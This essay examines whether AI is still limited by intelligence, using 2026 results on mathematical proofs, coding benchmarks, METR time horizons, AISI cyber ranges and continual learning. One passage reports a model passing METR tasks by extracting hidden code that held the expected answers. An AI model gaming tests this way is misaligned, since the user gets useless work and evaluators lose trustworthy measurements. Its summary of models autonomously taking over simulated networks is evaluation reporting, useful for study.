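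Attempts in mathematics are cheap as well. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's October results used $100 to $1,000 of computing. A failed proof harms nobody and uses up no materials, so developers can afford thousands of failures both in training and in the search for one proof. *Brute intelligence* describes an agent that makes dozens or hundreds of educated guesses, tests them, learns from the results and continues. The essay likens this to a million scientists working in a million laboratories on the same question. The comparison suits mathematics, but most of those guesses would be far slower and more expensive to test in real laboratories.

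Mathematicians also write down most of what they know. During training, a model can learn from the published work of the whole subject, including branches that no single person has mastered, and it can then look for useful results among them during a search. This especially helps when a problem requires connecting distant areas, one of the two possibilities Tao described. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that the quasi-Riemann proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

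Some of the relevant knowledge, however, was not written down. Alpöge's sense of which analogy to pursue came from years of thinking about the problem, and Claude probably could not have looked it up. This supports Wang's view that models need know-how as well as intelligence, but it also means the proof is not an example of a model succeeding without help like Alpöge's.

### How far does the result reach?

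At the very least, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a model can reason correctly at enormous length and contribute important ideas that an expert guiding it did not have. Nobody can dismiss the problem as a lucky pick because, as Yudkowsky argues in the comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Until November, a sceptic could say that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, and OpenAI's October release, with its many failures, is open to this objection.

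A result from 2 December makes it harder to argue that the expert is essential. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform the points of a space. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary geometry, maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself, apart from the part containing only zero. Anthropic published a counterexample, so the answer is no. The company credits an internal Claude model with the result and says its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert space, not a broader class of spaces for which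 mathematicians already had counterexamples.

The search for complicated elliptic curves provides more mixed evidence. These curves are given by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. Some pass through infinitely many points whose coordinates are both fractions. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points of this kind needed to generate all the others. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31, whereas the last human advance had taken 18 years. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude broke the record in days.

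By November the record rank was at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) points out that the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, pioneered in 2006. AI had done the part of the work best suited to search, because breaking a record takes only one curve, which a computer can check. The searches left open whether ranks have an upper limit, and settling that requires an argument about infinitely many curves.

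This limit is real, but it does not apply to all of mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, and that most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. The Riemann hypothesis is also a general claim, about infinitely many zeros. The elliptic curves mainly show that progress on one part of a problem can be very fast while the central question remains open.

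Experts have also been poor at predicting which problems AI will solve. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026. Claude did worse. Mowshowitz recounts that it put the chance at 0.05% when a user asked about a 40-day window.

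These failures are a good reason not to trust confident claims about what AI cannot do. They also count against Wang's assumption that difficulty lies on one scale. If the hypothesis was much easier for AI than people expected, other tasks may be much harder for AI than they seem to people. Williams imagines models that can solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The couple's families may disagree about what they want, the caterer may not answer, and nobody can repeat the day 5,000 times to choose the best result.

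Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, writes that machines now do mathematics better than any person ever has, but that many experimental scientists feel very differently about AI from mathematicians. Lin considers this normal, since most mathematicians saw no need to change careers when AI beat the best Go players in 2016. The comparison is only partly reassuring for experimenters, because AI caught up with mathematicians ten years later. However, a machine can practise mathematics almost as cheaply as Go, while experimental chemistry costs more to practise.

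## Do two years of gains in coding, cyber and agents fit the argument?

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, so Wang needs evidence from other kinds of work. He points to coding, cyber security and agents, and in Kanchwala's paraphrase he calls coding nearly solved. This work is closer to ordinary jobs than proving theorems is. A program has to run on somebody's computer, and a company network contains old software, forgotten accounts and settings that no textbook describes.

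Independent testers have documented large gains in coding, cyber and agents, but their causes are harder to establish. A new model may do more than the last because it reasons better, because its developers trained it on that kind of work, or because engineers gave it better tools and let it run for longer. We need to separate these causes to assess Wang's argument, because he thinks models are already intelligent enough but lack know-how and tooling.

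### From small repairs to a week's work

The best-known coding benchmark of the period, SWE-bench, uses bugs that people reported in real open-source programs. The model receives the bug report and the program's code from before the fix, and it has to change the code to fix the bug. Evaluators then run the project's own tests, some of which fail on the original code. The model gets credit only if those tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Nobody grades the code's style or whether the project's maintainers would want it.

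In late 2024 the best models solved about half of the 500 programmer-vetted problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Aaron Staley, commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts about AI progress, put the best score at about 64% in the spring of 2025 and 75% that August. Coding was improving quickly, but more slowly than predicted in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely fast AI progress, which had forecast 85% by the end of August.

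Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are now close to their maximum, so researchers combine several of them on one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index of this kind from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On software engineering, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 164. On mathematics, GPT-6 Astra holds the record with 170. The software gap is small, but if both skills depended on a single general ability, we would expect the same model to lead in both.

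A repair may take a programmer only a few minutes. To find out whether AI can manage longer work, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a time horizon. This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

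1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but tdo notes that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Those two figures make *b* about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure accurately. It still shows how far a 50% horizon is from the reliability an employer would want.

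The average also hides a lot of variation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, the month from which Wang dates the change. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in the technology publication The Information that put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 17-fold in the 15 months after GPT-5, which is close to that rate.

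Even people who follow these figures closely had expected less. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with about a one in five chance of more than 40. The figure reached the upper end of that range a month before the end of the year.

The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on tasks that take people far longer, though METR finds these abilities increasingly hard to measure. "About a week" is probably the right order of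 magnitude, but it is too uncertain to use as a precise figure.

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, the necessary tools and a definite test of success. METR compares the results with what a new employee or a freelancer could do, because someone who already knows a project would often be much faster. The tests therefore remove most of the need for know-how about a particular workplace and for connections to its systems, and measure something fairly close to raw intelligence. The rise from two hours to a week is good evidence for Wang's view that this ability has grown enormously, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how fast AI is closing the other gaps.

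### Is coding nearly solved?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. That is a very large change in two years, but writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Before AI, a programmer might have spent two days of a five-day week writing code and three deciding what to build, reading other people's changes and talking to users. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the programmer would finish the same work in three days and be about 1.7 times as productive.

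The figure also doesn't measure quality. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Code can pass every check and still be badly organised, undocumented or different from what the user wanted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

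Some models also pass the checks by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures. Cheating this way takes considerable skill, so it doesn't prove the model was unintelligent, but a program that passes its tests because its author looked up the answers is useless to the person who asked for it.

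Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter about language models, thinks models will be "superhuman distributed GPU engineers" in a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) uses this phrase to mean that they will outdo people at making AI training and services run efficiently across many chips. This work can be measured well automatically, for example by words processed per second or cost per answer. If even this kind of programming will take a few more years, it is premature to call coding "nearly solved". Lambert shares some of Wang's confidence about the direction, because he expects building software to become cheap and good ideas to become more valuable.

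Other kinds of computer work may be further behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to tasks such as driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is now a hundredth of software's, or 24 minutes instead of 40 hours, it would reach software's current level in two years at one doubling every 3.6 months. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the field improves as fast as coding, where developers can check answers automatically.

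### Breaking into test networks

Wang's evidence about cyber security is easier to examine than his remark about coding, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models on the same simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A model starts with some access to the network and has to take control of it without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, as of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises, and no model could complete an expert-level one until April 2025. These exercises are short and test one skill at a time. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps that build on one another, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the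 first model to finish it, though it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Within a month, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the December results. An unrelated technical fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

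| Range | When AISI reported it | Model | Runs in which the model took over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
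| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few runs, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the results on Zero Energy could not. A model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 very probably has a true success rate of at least 78%, because at any lower rate it would do so less than one time in twenty.

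The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not mean anyone with the public version can break into a real company. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, so cost would not deter many attackers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

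A modest improvement can take a model from no successes to complete success on a long task, even though such a leap looks like a new kind of mind. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time and cannot retry, it finishes about 3% of its runs. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72%. Real agents can retry, so the calculation is less exact for them, but small gains per step still make a large difference over any long chain of steps. The jump on Zero Energy may correctly measure how much more the newer models can accomplish while exaggerating how much more intelligent they are.

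Tests on separate problems do suggest a smaller difference. Irregular, a security company, gave two of the same models challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard ones than on easy ones. If the labels reflect what human experts find difficult, then different things are difficult for AI, which is another reason to doubt that all intellectual work lies on one scale. The last row matters more for Wang's argument, because GPT-6 Astra still falls short on the elite challenges and we can't tell from the scores whether it lacks intelligence, specialised knowledge or time.

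Outside the laboratory, the effects of these abilities are harder to see. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June review of the public evidence, mentions the sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. A capable model need not cause much damage, because an attacker also needs a motive, access to the target and a way around the model's safeguards. Wang could fairly cite this as a case in which intelligence is not what limits a model's effects.

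His most impressive single example would probably be HAWK, a method for signing electronic documents that was meant to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody was yet using HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

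The HAWK result is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems, because finding a flaw in a digital signature method is largely mathematics, where attempts take little effort and answers can be checked. Taking over a network requires more varied skills, so the AISI results add more to Wang's case, even though the networks were artificial.

### Better models or better tools?

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. If better scaffolds caused most of the gains since 2024, models may have been intelligent enough all along, as Wang's talk of plumbing would suggest. But models' limited ability was still holding agents back if most of the gains came from better models. Testers can separate the two effects by changing only the model or only the scaffold.

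In 2024, researchers at Princeton University tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench problems using three different setups. The model solved about 3% when it only received files that a search program had picked out, 11% with an ordinary command line, and 18% with SWE-agent, a scaffold with special commands for searching and editing code. The same model thus solved about six times as many problems without further training, though it still failed on more than four in five.

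Running models for longer can have a similar effect. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that they read and write, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens. Lambert expects much of the progress in the near term to come from extra computing of this kind with current tools, rather than from dramatic improvements in models' ability to do research. He also thinks the industry is limited largely by the need to find better ways to direct agents and deliver them to users. For example, he attributes the value of Muse, an agent from Wang's company, to an understanding of how agents work rather than to a more capable model.

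Noeri, a start-up whose announcement Clark quotes, goes further, saying that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform the leading models. But the company is describing its own research, and the small model relies on other models, which may be highly capable themselves.

Extra computing does little for a weak model, however. A chart of results on The Last Ones in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* shows that older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, whereas Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber improve steeply after the first million tokens. More computing has become valuable because models have become good enough to use it. If computing and ability work together in this way, it makes little sense to say that only one of them is the limit.

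Comparisons that keep the setting the same are stronger evidence against the idea that better tools explain the gains. With safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy in every attempt, while its GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The extra access at the start cannot explain the difference, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had it too. On Irregular's test of full attack scenarios, average success rose from 27% to 59% between the same two models. METR's older measurements also count against the tools explanation, since METR ran most models in one scaffold, with slight changes for two early OpenAI models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Later comparisons are less controlled because METR now chooses among several scaffolds to get the best performance from each model.

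Tools and running time therefore account for some of the gains, but a large part came from the models. When METR tested OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model still lacked something that better access or a longer run would probably not have supplied. Wang's "no longer" allows for this, since it implies that intelligence used to be a limit. But if he is right, the change happened within months of his essay, and people could have wrongly made the same claim at any earlier point. In May, a reader of AISI's results might have concluded that models had mastered network attacks, because one had beaten both of the institute's ranges. The next OpenAI model then failed to beat a harder range. The elite challenges may be today's equivalent of that harder range.

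### Practice as well as reasoning

Wang could reasonably reply that a newer model differs from an older one in more than its ability to reason, because its developers have also trained it on more of the relevant work. GPT-6 Astra's success where GPT-5.6 Sol failed shows that the older model itself lacked something, but that may have been know-how rather than reasoning ability.

This is plausible because developers train models with reinforcement learning in many practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A model might repair a program in one environment and operate a spreadsheet in another. Lambert writes that a surprising number of companies selling such material have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He says that many researchers complain about the quality of what they buy, but that the leading laboratories see a clear return from it. The laboratories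 would be unlikely to pay so much if general reasoning were enough.

The timing of the gains fits this account too. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links spending on reinforcement learning to the faster growth of time horizons, which rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold afterwards. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing and developers can no longer multiply their spending on it so easily. That slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

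But practice cannot have supplied the particular answers, because Zero Energy's designers had not built in a route for a model to recognise, and no published attack on HAWK was as strong as the one Mythos Preview found. Practice can still give a model a sense of where to look and which failures to ignore, the same sense that experienced programmers and security experts rely on. Reasoning and know-how probably improved together in these two cases, and the scores measure only their combined effect.

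This supports Wang's forecast more than his wording. If developers can add know-how to a model by building practice tasks, one of his three gaps may close quickly wherever they can score the results automatically. But the gains then do not show that know-how was still a limit when intelligence no longer was, because the same training improved both. They also give little reason to expect equal progress in fields where results are hard to score.

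In its newest results, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did so well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

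These failures come from the same generation of models that can complete a week of programming. Better access to files would probably not have helped, since designing a test mostly takes thought. The models may still reason too poorly about open-ended questions, or they may lack the mostly unwritten knowledge that METR's researchers have gained from years of watching tests go wrong.

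## Is domain know-how something other than intelligence?

A new researcher at METR would not know how tests of AI go wrong. She would learn by watching colleagues discard designs and having a few of her own fail, and within a year or two she might well be writing useful tests. Few people would say she had become more intelligent. But if a model spent the same time with the same colleagues and made no progress, many people would conclude that it was less intelligent than her, even if it was very good at mathematics.

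Having know-how is different from being able to acquire it, and Wang's sentence does not separate the two. A brilliant surgeon cannot land an aeroplane if nobody has taught her to fly. Being able to learn in a reasonable number of lessons is much closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. So even if Wang is right that models lack know-how, they may still lack intelligence too.

Know-how can matter more than money or a famous name. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, recalls the race to build the first aeroplane. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his machine fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights, who were bicycle mechanics, knew that a bicycle is unstable and stays up because the rider keeps correcting it, and they applied this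 to flight. Their know-how won the race because they could apply it to a new problem, which they could not have learned to do in a bicycle shop.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. A claims handler at an insurance company may know which local builder always quotes too much, and she could tell a new colleague in ten seconds. Other know-how is much harder to pass on. The same handler reads a water damage claim and feels that something is off. If her manager asks why, she mentions the dates, but she has approved plenty of claims with similar dates. After reading thousands of claims and learning which were false, she recognises a pattern she cannot describe.

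The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, traces the idea to his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, where he wrote that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they are likely to miss much of this knowledge.

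*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how much AI agents depend on written know-how. Agents attempt 60 research projects from eleven sciences, given the full procedure, only the name of the method, or only the goal and the data. According to Turing Post, scores fall sharply when the written procedure is removed, and removing the rest of the help makes little further difference.

The agents do much better once somebody supplies the know-how, which fits Wang's argument, but their lower scores without it could also reflect a lack of intelligence. A good scientist with only a goal and some data would try to devise a procedure. The agents' failure points to a lack of intelligence if they already knew enough to work the procedure out, and to a lack of know-how if it depends on the habits of a particular field. The results also date from August, and stronger models have appeared since.

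### Two definitions of intelligence

There is no agreed definition of intelligence that could settle the question. Brock (2026) notes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions, no two of which quite agreed.

Legg and Hutter's own definition, from 2007, is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

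intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × *V*.

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

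On this definition, the insurance office is another environment. An agent that arrives ignorant but learns quickly still earns most of the reward, while one that never learns keeps losing it. Poor learning on the job is therefore a lack of intelligence, and so is poor use of experiments. Only plumbing is clearly separate from intelligence, because an agent without a login cannot act in the office at all. Two of Wang's three gaps would then be at least partly gaps in intelligence. He could reply that a model might still beat people on total score, since high scores in some environments can make up for low scores in others, but a high total would not guarantee his prediction that AI will surpass people in every field.

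François Chollet, an AI researcher who proposed another definition in 2019, objected to judging intelligence by skill alone. With enough training examples, developers can buy almost any level of skill at a given task, and the score then reflects their spending. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly,

intelligence = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience).

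Suppose two trainees start with the same knowledge and become equally good at spotting false claims, one after 500 files and the other after 500,000. They now have the same know-how, but the first learned about 1,000 times as efficiently.

Chollet's definition supports Wang's distinction between know-how and intelligence, but it also makes his claim that intelligence is no longer the limit harder to defend. By that definition, a model that needs an enormous number of examples to learn what a trainee learns from a few hundred files is short of intelligence, and more examples will make it more skilled but not more intelligent.

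The available comparisons suggest that models do need enormous amounts of data. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) calls this close to a million-fold difference, though 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times as many and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it leaves out what a child sees and touches, and because a model learns about far more subjects than any adult. Patel's example of driving partly answers the first objection. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel finds that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even when the teenager's 16 years of physical experience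 are counted.

### What the ARC-AGI puzzles show

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to test his definition. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little more than counting and recognising shapes, so specialised knowledge is almost useless.

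Wang could point to the results from December 2024, when he says the change in AI began. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the cost limit and 88% with far more computing, whereas GPT-4o had scored about 5%. But OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and Chollet's measure counts such experience against a score. When the foundation released a harder set in March 2025, o3 scored about 3%. By December 2025, a version of GPT-5.2 had passed 50% on the harder set.

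The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the aim, and the score depends on how many moves this takes compared with how many a person needs. People could finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. That result is older than GPT-6, so the gap may have narrowed a great deal. But *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 24 November 2026) still lists how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between them and current AI.

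Scores on the first two versions started low and rose quickly once developers had a target. Models may have become better at learning in general, or developers may have trained them to solve one kind of puzzle after another. If it was mostly the second, models should score low at first on each new version, as they did on the third.

### Why models stop learning after training

Continual learning means gaining lasting skill from experience on the job, after training has ended. People do this without trying, but models mostly do not, because their abilities depend on their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally keep these fixed once a model is in use. One set of weights may serve millions of customers, so a change that helped an insurer could make the model worse for a hospital or reveal one customer's secrets to another. Developers also test a model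 before they release it, and those tests would be much less useful if the model kept changing afterwards.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but cannot form new ones. A model can learn within a session from its context, the text available to it, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Patel noticed this when he wrote essays with a model. Its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the changes. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became good, but by the next session the model had lost his preferences.

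A longer context helps only up to a point. If an insurance file takes 2,000 tokens, a context of a million tokens holds 500 files, far fewer than the thousands the claims handler learned from. The model can also save notes in memory files and read them later. This works well for facts such as the name of the expensive builder, but not for the handler's hunch, because she couldn't put that in a note either. Even in programming, where most things are already written down, Patel found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

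He compares this way of teaching to a saxophone class in which each pupil gets one attempt. The teacher sends the pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone. Even the most careful notes would not be enough to teach a pupil to play.

Developers can also train the model further on what happens at work, but it can then lose general abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, has seen this begin after hundreds of small updates from worked examples, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a discussion between Patel and three AI researchers. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it protects the old abilities but adds little new knowledge.

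Some researchers doubt that this obstacle will last. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has founded a company to build agents that learn continually, which gives him an incentive to be optimistic, but he also says language models are only about a quarter of intelligence. The three researchers expect the gap between model updates to shrink from months to weeks, then days, then hours. O'Neill describes a coding model that already comes close. Its maker, Cursor, tests a new version every five hours and releases it if it does better than the last.

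### Patel's argument and his change of mind

In June 2025, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website that the lack of continual learning was the main reason companies got so little human-like work out of AI. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to build tools to tidy transcripts or choose clips from his interviews, and rated the models five out of ten at such work. His human editors also had plenty to learn at first, but they kept improving. He predicted that if AI progress stopped that day, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

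Patel wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and only secondarily because of their "raw intelligence". Like Wang, he treated know-how as separate from intelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a reply that people often regard the speed at which someone learns on the job as part of intelligence. IQ tests measure how well people think when they get an answer within minutes, while on a job it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. People who do well on such tests usually also learn quickly on the job, but AI is relatively weak at learning on the job.

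Greenblatt considers the weakness a matter of degree. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. In 2025 he also thought models often failed for the simpler reason that they got confused. At the time they could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task. Now that time horizons are around a week, confusion is a much smaller problem and slow learning matters more by comparison. Wang may therefore be right that the bottleneck has moved, but if Greenblatt uses "intelligence" in its normal sense, it has moved from one part of intelligence to another.

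Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares Patel's concern about continual learning. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. He said the second would probably have the better career, and that today's models are more like the first. If he is right, a model lacks know-how in a new field largely because it cannot generalise well enough from what it learned in others.

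On the other side, Patel points out that developers first used reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programs, and that the same methods now help in many other areas. This is a kind of generalisation, though it may have required a lot of extra training in each area.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as next year. He still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Problems but cannot be his video editor. He has become more optimistic because he expects AI to automate AI research, which would then supply the missing abilities. He still differs from Wang, who says that intelligence is no longer what is missing, because he thinks that part of it is missing and will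 come soon.

### Can perplexity measure general ability?

A single measure of general ability would make it easier to tell who is right. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day Wang's essay appeared, records how well its models predict its own code. Eight days later, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

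Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains the calculation. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its surprise was −log₂ *p* bits. A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have surprises of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, so here it is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

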